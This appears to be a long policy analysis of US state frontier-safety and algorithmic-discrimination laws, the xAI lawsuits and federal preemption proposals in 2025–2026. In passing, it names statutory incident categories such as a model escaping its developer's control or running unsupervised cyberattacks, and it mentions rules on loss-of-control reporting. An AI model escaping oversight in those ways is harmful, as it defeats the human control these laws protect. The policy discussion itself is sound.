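Congress failed to override state AI laws in 2025, so states could keep passing them, and safety advocates gained more from this than ethics advocates did. In January 2025 no state had a frontier-safety law, meaning one that requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo audits. By July 2026 California, New York and Illinois each had one. Over the same eighteen months, the governors of Virginia and California vetoed bills on automated decisions, Texas limited its law to intentional discrimination, and Colorado repealed the country's broadest statute against algorithmic discrimination before any company had to comply with it.

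Counting statutes overstates the safety camp's success, though. Its three laws require large developers to do little more than most were already doing. The ethics camp also won several rules that attracted less notice because they extended older civil rights or privacy law.

### Three frontier-safety laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 mostly requires developers to write down how they handle catastrophic risk, publish the document and follow it (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

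The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. Its heavier duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only incidents of the kinds listed in the act count, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack the model carries out without human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's control.

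Each company chooses its own danger thresholds, and the act doesn't forbid releasing a model that exceeds them. But a company that violates its own published framework breaks the law. This is the main difference from the accord Trump signed with six companies in September 2026, which nobody can enforce.

New York's version started out tougher. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes it as the first major state AI law to pass after Trump's order against such laws.

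The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, brought the act much closer to SB 53. They cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. They also removed the ban on dangerous releases. The final law lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this difference as a marked departure from California's law. The state also gave a new office in its financial regulator the power to write further rules.

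Illinois restored the audit requirement in Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The auditors will check whether a company keeps its own commitments, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups warned about liability and the effects on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. Dougherty (2026) reported that legislators estimated the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market and hoped companies would treat the shared rules as a national standard.

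California has since gone further with SB 813, a 2026 law under which the state will certify independent organisations to verify AI companies' safety claims (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety rules, which may extend incident reporting to cases where a company loses control of a model.

Some frontier bills failed or were weakened. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final votes. In Utah, a Republican bill would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. It died in early 2026 after the White House told legislators that it categorically opposed the bill. The administration's hostility to state AI laws extended beyond discrimination laws.

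### How Colorado gave up its duty of care

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the ethics camp's biggest state-level victory. It applied to "high-risk" systems that made, or substantially influenced, decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers and deployers (the businesses that use a system on people) had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year.

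Polis, a Democrat, had doubts about the bill when he signed it. He wrote that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent. Trump's officials later made much the same objection. Legislators failed to amend the law in the 2025 session, and in a special session that August they only postponed it from February to June 2026.

Musk's xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026. It made six constitutional claims, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. One claim was that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that Colorado would force xAI to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views.

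The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later, relying on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law made companies prevent unintentional disparities between races and sexes but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress historic wrongs. Harmeet Dhillon, head of the department's civil rights division, said such laws made companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

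The equal protection argument has some legal basis. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a city could not discard a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed, unless it had strong evidence that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. A software company that adjusts rankings by race to even out the results could face a similar problem. But a company can test for disparities and drop a criterion that has nothing to do with the job without treating any applicant differently because of race. The exemption for diversity was probably harder for Colorado to defend than the duty of care.

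No court decided the question. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that on 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's law until after a ruling on an injunction that xAI had not yet requested. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had joined the request for a pause. Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May.

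The lawsuit may well have hurried legislators along, but it probably didn't force the repeal, despite what the dates suggest. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the new text to a bipartisan committee. It attributes the committee's creation to wider worries about overregulation, reflected in Trump's campaign against state laws and the European Union's decision to delay parts of its own AI Act. Votes of 34–1 and 57–6 in a legislature with a Democratic majority also show that the ethics camp had lost the support of most Democrats.

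### What is left in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Like Trump's rules for federal agencies, it doesn't require anyone to look for unequal results. Instead, it gives people the right to know that software influenced a decision about them, correct false data and ask for a human review. EPIC complained in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the rewrite removed many important safety and testing requirements.

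But Colorado's discrimination law still applies to these decisions, and the act strengthens it in one way. Software vendors often write contracts that make the customer pay if somebody sues. Under the act, neither a vendor nor a customer can use a contract to escape liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination, and courts must divide liability according to fault.

Enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new rights, and until 2030 he or she must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for the act's first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

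The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. In October, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another twelve months, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The attorney general's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that the promise would not bind it later. At the same stage, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, asked for stronger rules.

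xAI's case may not be over either. The April order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) refers to SB 24-205 and to any legislation that replaces it, so the company may be able to challenge the new act in the same lawsuit. In October Mills still described enforcement as suspended. Lawyers were nonetheless preparing clients for the January date in late November.

### Vetoes, a narrower law and a third attempt

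Virginia's legislature passed House Bill 2094 in early 2025, which included duties of care and impact assessments similar to Colorado's. Glenn Youngkin, the Republican governor, vetoed it that March. He called it burdensome, said the state would lose jobs and investment, and argued existing laws already dealt with discrimination.

Texas began with a similar proposal, a bill introduced in December 2024 by Republican legislator Giovanni Capriglione that included duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination. He replaced it the following spring with House Bill 149, which became law. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Using a biased program to rank job applicants therefore does not violate the Texas law if there is no sign that the bias was deliberate, although a rejected applicant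 could still sue under federal employment law.

California's SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers about automated decision systems and barred them from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. He objected that it would burden employers using even innocuous tools, and pointed to privacy regulations that would partly overlap with it. A broader California bill on automated decisions, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had stalled three years in a row.

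In Connecticut, Democratic state senator James Maroney got broad AI bills through the Senate in 2024 and 2025. Both died in the House, where opposition from Ned Lamont, the Democratic governor, had discouraged a vote. The third attempt succeeded in June 2026. Mills reports that the new act covers hiring software, companion chatbots, synthetic media and frontier models. Since October it has required employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI contributed to the layoffs. Under the act, using an automated system is no defence to a discrimination claim, but the act does not revive the general duty of care in Colorado's original law.

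### Where discrimination rules survived

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024 with House Bill 3773. Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion or dismissal, or use postcodes as a substitute for race. They must also tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. The amendment does not require proof of intent, and workers can go to court after filing a complaint with the state's civil rights agency. AI Law Tracker lists it as in effect since 1 January 2026. The discrimination law closest to what the ethics camp wanted has outlasted Colorado's with far less controversy.

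California also acted through its agencies. Civil Rights Council regulations in effect since October 2025 clarify that employment discrimination law, including its disparate-impact test, applies to automated systems. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a court may consider whether they tested for bias. The state's privacy agency has written separate rules on automated decisions, which it narrowed in 2025 after complaints from business and Newsom. Those rules apply from January 2027.

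| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Enforcement and maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (frontier safety) | Frontier developers; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Attorney general; $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (frontier safety) | Much the same | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
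| Illinois SB 315 (frontier safety) | Much the same | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (discrimination) | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination; impact assessments | Attorney general; $20,000 per violation | Repealed in May 2026; never took effect |
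| Colorado SB 26-189 (automated decisions) | Developers and deployers of software that materially influences important decisions | Documentation, notice, correction of data, human review | Attorney general; $20,000 per violation, usually after a chance to fix it | Takes effect 1 January 2027; lawsuit unresolved |
| Virginia HB 2094 (discrimination) | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Reasonable care; impact assessments | Attorney general; $10,000 per violation | Vetoed in March 2025 |
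| Texas HB 149 (discrimination) | Developers and deployers | No AI intended to discriminate unlawfully | Attorney general; $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot fix | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 7 (employment) | Employers | Notice; human review of discipline and dismissal | Labor commissioner; $500 per violation | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| Illinois HB 3773 (discrimination) | Employers | No AI with discriminatory effects; notice to workers | Civil rights agency and private lawsuits; damages and penalties | In force since January 2026 |

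### A hiring program and a frontier model

Suppose a company with 40 employees sells a program that scores job applicants, and a supermarket chain in Denver uses the scores to decide whom to interview. From January 2027 the vendor must tell the chain the program's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limitations, and how to monitor it and review its results. The vendor must also tell the chain about important updates and keep records for three years.

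The supermarket chain must post a notice that it uses such software. When the software contributes to a rejection, the chain has 30 days to explain in plain language the software's role and how the applicant can respond. An applicant whose file wrongly lists a criminal conviction can have it corrected, but has no right to correct the score. The applicant can also request a review by a trained person with authority to change the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under SB 24-205, the vendor and the chain would also have had to take reasonable care that the scores did not discriminate.

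If the chain also hires in California, that state's privacy rules may not apply. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover software that replaces human decision-making, so they do not cover the program if a recruiter understands its scores, weighs other information and can overrule it. They also exempt businesses below certain size thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. If the rules do apply, the chain must explain the program before using it. But it need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the program only to assess ability to do the job and the program works without unlawful discrimination. The Civil Rights Council's rules would apply whether or not the privacy rules do.

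In California, for example, a developer with $2 billion in revenue must publish its safety framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played. About every three months, it must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Staff who work on these risks must have an anonymous way to raise concerns. The company does not need permission to release the model, and members of the public gain no individual rights.

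Colorado's act would barely affect this developer. It exempts a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions about people and its usage policy forbids using its output for such decisions. A recruiter who ignores that policy and asks the chatbot to rank candidates is still responsible for the result. The hiring vendor has no obligations under SB 53 because it hasn't trained a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act likewise doesn't cover companies that only build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

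The maximum penalty is $1 million in California and $20,000 per violation in Colorado, where the consumer protection law can count each affected person as a separate violation. If the supermarket chain failed to explain its decision to 100 rejected applicants, it could owe up to $2 million, twice the maximum for a frontier developer that didn't publish its framework.

### Lawsuits over other state AI laws

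xAI has sued over at least two other state laws. One is a 2024 California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, a disclosure that ethics advocates had demanded for years. That case has reached the federal appeals court for the western states. There the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, argued that the law helps people understand AI products and places no obvious undue burden on xAI's speech.

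The other suit concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. xAI sued days before the law took effect in August 2026. On 4 September a judge refused to block the law, mainly because the company had waited about three months and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

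None of the three laws is a frontier-safety law, although xAI trains frontier models. SB 53 is probably harder to attack as compelled speech, because a company describes its own procedures and the state does not tell it what its models should produce. The law also costs companies little to follow. Colorado's experience suggests a weak constitutional claim can still help a company when legislators already want to change the law.

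### Why frontier laws did better

The number of businesses a law covers explains much of the difference. SB 53's main duties apply to a handful of rich companies, while many opponents of Colorado's law were businesses that only used software. The new Colorado act reflects their concerns, with special provisions for insurers, hospitals, lenders, schools and makers of medical devices. Every state legislator has such employers in the district, but frontier developers are concentrated in a few cities. However, the Illinois employment law covers far more businesses than SB 53, so breadth alone can't explain the difference.

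The cost of compliance depended partly on what companies were already doing. In SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, so the law made a common practice compulsory and more consistent. A regional bank or a small clinic had no programme for testing its software for bias. Nobody had good figures for what one would cost, and Crenshaw complained in October that Colorado had published no estimate even for its weaker new rules. The Illinois and California employment rules required less new work from employers because they applied existing discrimination law to a new tool without requiring yearly assessments.

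Legislators also preferred disclosure to new legal duties, whichever camp wanted the law. SB 1047 would have imposed a duty to prevent critical harm, and Newsom vetoed it. New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases, and Colorado replaced a duty of care with notices and reviews. The two kinds of law have therefore become more alike than the camps' fortunes suggest. The safety camp benefited from losing its ambitious bill first, because it then had a year to design one that Newsom would sign. Supporters of Colorado's discrimination law had already won an ambitious law and spent two years trying to keep it. Illinois's audits show that a state can now go beyond disclosure, but they only check whether companies keep promises they wrote themselves.

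Attacks on diversity policy explain why Washington singled out Colorado. In Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*, David Sacks complained that the state had outlawed "a thing they call algorithmic discrimination", by which he meant liability for disparate impact. The same hostility to disparate impact probably helped shape the Texas law, but it explains much less about the other defeats. Polis and Lamont had objected before Trump returned to office, Youngkin's veto was mainly about cost, and Newsom, who vetoed SB 7, was one of Trump's most prominent opponents.

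Industry support helped the frontier laws, though companies gave it partly because legislators had already removed the provisions they disliked most. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported the Illinois bill, which included audits. By then a large developer had reason to prefer three similar state laws to three different ones. Companies that sell or use hiring software had less to gain from a similar bargain, because a uniform duty to look for discrimination might produce evidence that plaintiffs could use against them.

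Better organisation among safety advocates is the weakest of these explanations. They benefited from having a single model to copy, and Illinois legislators took most of their text from California and New York. But supporters of the discrimination bills had tried the same approach earlier. Maroney had convened a working group of legislators from dozens of states, including sponsors of the Colorado and Virginia bills. Its members circulated common definitions and got similar bills through several chambers, then lost most of them to vetoes, veto threats or later amendments.

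### Did the camps support each other's bills?

Some groups belonged to both camps. Encode began in 2020 as a student campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores, a typical ethics-camp cause. Five years later it co-sponsored SB 53. The California Legislature (2025) lists the other sponsors as the Secure AI Project, a safety group, and Economic Security California Action, which works on market power and had also sponsored SB 1047.

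That mixture influenced the text of SB 53, which provides for a group to plan a public computing cluster, with three seats for labour organisations and three for ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups. The act also stops California's cities from writing their own rules on catastrophic risk but does not affect their power to regulate discrimination. However, the planning group depends on separate funding from the legislature, and the act does not require developers to check their models for bias.

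There is less evidence of safety groups helping ethics advocates in return. EPIC worked with a consumer federation and a children's group to ask for stronger Colorado rules, and unions led the campaign for SB 7. There is little sign that safety groups opposed either measure or put much effort into it. They had no obvious reason to object, since Colorado's rules barely affected the companies they worried about, but defending a law that Republicans called woke could have lost them Republican votes for frontier bills in states such as Utah.

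AI ethics advocates had less reason to treat SB 53 as a distraction than they had with the extinction warnings of 2023, because the act did not weaken any discrimination law. But largely separate campaigns backed the two bills that reached Governor Newsom in autumn 2025, and only one became law. In 2026, Connecticut's legislators covered frontier safety and discrimination in a single act, so anyone who tries to repeal it will face unions, parents and safety advocates together.

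## Would a federal bargain protect frontier safety at the expense of civil rights?

The safety camp's progress in the states gave it something to bargain with in Washington. From October 2025, a few writers and legislators proposed that Congress require frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk and, in exchange, bar states from passing some kinds of AI law. Safety advocates would get a national rule, and accelerationists would get less state regulation. The ethics camp would get little and might lose state laws on discrimination and privacy.

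The first bipartisan House draft based on this bargain appeared in June 2026. Leading safety groups opposed it, and seven weeks later its sponsors introduced a version that would override far fewer state laws.

### Dean Ball's three-year pause

Dean Ball helped draft the order against "woke AI" while working for the Trump administration. After he left, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published his proposal *Be It Enacted* on 2 October 2025, three days after Newsom signed SB 53. Ball also wrote a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*.

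Under the bill, a company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years would have to publish a safety framework. The framework would describe how the company tests for catastrophic risks, what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold, and when it would stop training or deployment. Developers of very popular chatbots, or of chatbots made for children, would have to publish a "model spec", a document describing how the model is supposed to behave. The FTC would enforce both rules.

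In return, for three years states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning pricing algorithms, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. The disclosure rules for developers would be permanent, so on paper the safety camp's gains would outlast the accelerationists'.

The discrimination clause covered both intentional discrimination and disparate impact in jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care, but it applied only to rules about how developers build, train, evaluate or release a model. Illinois could still have penalised an employer for using a hiring program with discriminatory effects, but it could not have passed a new law requiring the program's vendor to test for those effects before selling it. A vendor that only fine-tuned another company's model would also have counted as a developer, so the clause reached well beyond the big laboratories.

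Ball's bill would have replaced state disclosure rules with federal ones, but it offered no replacement for state rules on algorithmic discrimination. In the version of his essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he argued that people harmed by AI could already sue under the common law, which judges develop through cases on matters such as negligence, and that existing civil rights laws would still apply. Suing is a reasonable remedy for someone whose chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, but it is less help to a job applicant who never learns that a program rejected her. The ethics camp had asked for testing and notice for this reason.

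### Anton Leicht's advice to safety advocates

A week later, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, the AI politics writer Anton Leicht urged the safety camp to negotiate. He argued that voters were beginning to care about AI because of jobs and children, and that politicians would respond with laws on those subjects. He predicted that catastrophic risk would not become a popular cause in the same way, so safety advocates and accelerationists would both lose influence to people who cared less about how the technology worked.

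He did not think the coalition against the moratorium would help pass a frontier-safety bill. Unions and child-safety groups had joined safety advocates in opposing the moratorium because it threatened laws that each group cared about, but they had no similar reason to work for a frontier-safety bill. If safety advocates attached a frontier clause to a child-safety bill, he expected their partners to drop the clause as soon as it endangered the rest of the bill. Accelerationists had also raised $100 million for a political fund, Leading the Future, which could scare members of Congress out of even meeting with safety groups.

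Leicht advised safety advocates to make a deal before their position got worse. He thought Ball's offer was too low because it mostly repeated what California had just enacted. In his view, a fair deal would include something like light testing of models before release, and in exchange Congress would override state laws on some other subjects as well as frontier safety.

Leicht openly said that safety advocates would have to keep the usual language on "current harms" out of the bill, because adding it would make the deal "much less enticing for the accelerationists". He also recommended negotiating in private. Organisations that risked losing allies could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while letting congressional offices know that they weren't fighting the bill. Civil rights groups that had worked with those organisations against the moratorium would have been right to call this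 a betrayal, and Leicht accepted that it would damage the safety camp's relations with its allies.

Safety advocates had other reasons to refuse. California's law was already in force and seemed fairly safe, so a federal version would have added little. Many expected a friendlier Congress after the 2026 midterms. And if they negotiated and the bill then failed, they would have damaged their alliances without gaining anything.

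Accelerationists could refuse a bargain because they thought they were winning. In a second essay, *The Devil You Know*, Leicht argued that the "tech right", his name for David Sacks and like-minded people around Trump, had money and expertise but few voters, so Republicans worried about jobs and children could push them aside. He thought Sacks attacked safety advocates so often partly because the party had no "AI safety senators" to take offence. By late November 2025, Leading the Future had chosen its first target, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht wrote that this choice had made opponents of preemption doubt that the accelerationists would negotiate in good faith, since most people regarded Bores and his bill as moderate.

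His forecast was partly wrong. He had written that "warning shots", meaning frightening incidents short of a catastrophe, would not be enough to win frontier-safety rules. But in April 2026 Claude Mythos alarmed officials who had ignored the subject, and in July Illinois required yearly audits without a bargain over other laws. He was right, though, that some supporters of preemption would accept frontier rules in exchange for it.

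### The White House offer of March 2026

The White House published its own legislative framework in March 2026, as Trump's December order required. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center of the Debate* (2026) lists six themes: children, energy, intellectual property, censorship, education and work, and a light federal touch. Neither discrimination nor catastrophic risk is among them. The White House also asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026).

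States would lose AI laws that were unduly burdensome or inconsistent with federal policy, but they would keep control over their own use of AI and certain laws that apply to everyone. An article in the online journal Just Security objected that "undue burden" has no established meaning in preemption law, so nobody could know in advance which state laws would survive.

The bargain offered safety advocates little in return for the loss of state laws. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a critique posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, agreed with several of the proposals on children but objected that developers would not have to disclose anything about frontier risks.

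### The Great American AI Act

A more serious offer came from the House on 4 June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment before introducing it. Two more members of each party joined them. Trahan wrote that she came to support the bill because of Mythos (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

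Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out the duties. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model, including its risks and what the company had done about them;
- report critical safety incidents to CAISI, by the same deadlines as in California;
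- hire an auditor licensed by CAISI to check that it was following its framework and that the framework was good enough.

Fines could reach $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could help enforce the rules. CAISI would get a permanent basis in law and $100 million a year, up from the current $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

Much of this came from the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI who calls himself "an AI safety guy", argued that the federal version would be considerably stronger. A company can satisfy California's law with a thin document, as he thinks xAI has done. The draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard for such documents. In Illinois, companies will choose and pay their auditors under vague rules, so auditors may compete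 for business by being lenient. Under the draft, CAISI could refuse to license an auditor that did this.

Bullock also found that the draft did not make clear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate, and that it protected whistleblowers who reported a breach of federal law but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal. According to Obernolte's summary, auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. That immunity would remove one of their reasons to be careful.

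Discrimination, the ethics camp's main concern, appeared in the draft only as an exception to the ban on state laws. No provision required anyone to look for discrimination or prevent it. For workers, the draft would require an employer announcing a mass layoff to say whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share of the job losses. It also gave accelerationists a study of whether the government pressures AI companies to limit speech, the subject of Jim Jordan's letters in 2025.

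### How far does "development" reach?

The draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempted laws that apply generally, common-law claims, and rules on how people deploy or use AI. Trahan's office said general laws on civil rights, workplace protection and consumer privacy would survive.

Even by the sponsors' account, the ethics camp would have lost something. Trahan's office said the draft would override California's law on training data, which xAI has challenged in court, and part of the state's law requiring watermarks on AI-generated media.

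Beyond those two, much depended on the definition of "development", which included choosing what to train a model to do, training or fine-tuning it, and evaluating before release whether it met "applicable safety or capability thresholds". If a state required a vendor to test its hiring program for racial disparities before selling it, the vendor could argue that the state was regulating pre-release evaluation, and therefore development. A law that told employers not to use a program that produced such disparities would regulate use instead, and would probably survive.

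The line is harder to maintain than it looks, because vendors often have to change a model to make it behave differently. Bullock thought courts would judge a state law by its practical effect, whatever the legislature calls it. He relied on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat. The Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law reserved to the federal government. By the same reasoning, a state law on selling AI could count as a law on developing it if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

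On that reading, Bullock expected the draft to override Colorado's 2026 act on automated decisions and some of California's privacy rules on such decisions. He may have overstated the effect on Colorado's act, since much of it covers the duties of employers and landlords to applicants. The act's requirement that vendors describe their training data seems more likely to be overridden. A state that wanted to revive Colorado's original duty of care for developers would have had to wait until the ban expired.

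The exemption for generally applicable laws was also uncertain. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025), Bullock wrote that experts agree on very little about what the phrase covers. A statute that forbids every employer to discriminate is plainly general, but the Illinois employment law mentions AI by name, so its defenders would probably have to rely on the exemption for rules on use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that many state laws put duties on both developers and users. A court would then have to decide how much of such a law to keep.

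### Who opposed the draft

The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft the day it came out. They said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that many of the groups they had consulted thought it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026)). Co-chair Ted Lieu later promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.

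Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* reproduces a letter against the draft signed by more than 130 organisations, including large unions such as AFSCME and SEIU, the Consumer Federation of America, the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS and the AI Now Institute. The signatories thought some of the frontier rules were worth passing, but saw no reason to give up state laws in exchange. They argued that companies would claim in court that almost any AI law regulates development, and that a state attorney general with a small budget would hesitate to bring a case.

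One of their examples was weak. They warned that the ban could remove protection against an algorithm that denies loans based on race, but general lending law already forbids that, and the draft exempted general laws. Their point about the cost of litigation was stronger. xAI's lawsuit may have hurried Colorado into replacing its discrimination law, though no court had ruled on xAI's claims.

The ACLU said the draft could block anything from privacy rules and antidiscrimination requirements to AI safety laws. Trump's order on disparate impact had also removed much of the federal support for the general laws that the draft spared. About 200 state legislators from both parties expressed much the same worry as the ACLU in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, published on 16 June. They listed laws against developing AI "in a way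 that discriminates against workers or homebuyers" among those at risk. The signatories included Bores, James Maroney of Connecticut and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California, who had written some of the main state bills on frontier safety or automated decisions.

The draft also had critics among the accelerationists it was supposed to win over. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from groups representing AI companies, as well as from labour and civil society. The White House had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

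### Did safety groups take the deal?

Two safety organisations immediately rejected the draft bill. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called the override of state laws a "generational mistake". His group had begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state before the draft was released. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it too weak to keep Americans safe from advanced AI and said it did not justify overriding the states (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). His alliance also signed the letter with the unions and civil rights groups.

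Both refusals went beyond frontier safety. Steinhauser mentioned child safety and consumer protection. In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, a statement for Carson's organisation, MacKenzie said civil rights enforcement was among the things at stake. This is some evidence that safety groups would not trade away the ethics camp's laws, but it is not conclusive, because the groups also had their own reason to oppose the draft, which overrode state frontier-safety laws too.

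Individual safety researchers were more willing to bargain. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He wanted Congress to override only the state laws it was replacing. If the sponsors made that clear, he expected "an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community" to support the bill or stay neutral. He objected to the wider ban mainly because it would stop states from responding to new dangers between 2027 and 2029. He said the ban would remove Colorado's act, but he didn't give discrimination as a reason to reject the bill.

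The safety camp refused this exchange, but some of its members were open to a narrower one. Steinhauser's test, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", would allow a deal. The disagreement was more about the terms of a deal than about whether to make one, and Bullock's terms did not include federal civil rights protections.

### The narrower bill

On 12 June, eight days after the draft appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5, an Anthropic model in the same class as Mythos. In practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock thought the episode showed why Congress should act, because the government had used a power designed for other purposes and given the company no hearing. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* likewise argued that such unpredictable interventions had left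 "more room than ever" for a deal in Congress on model development.

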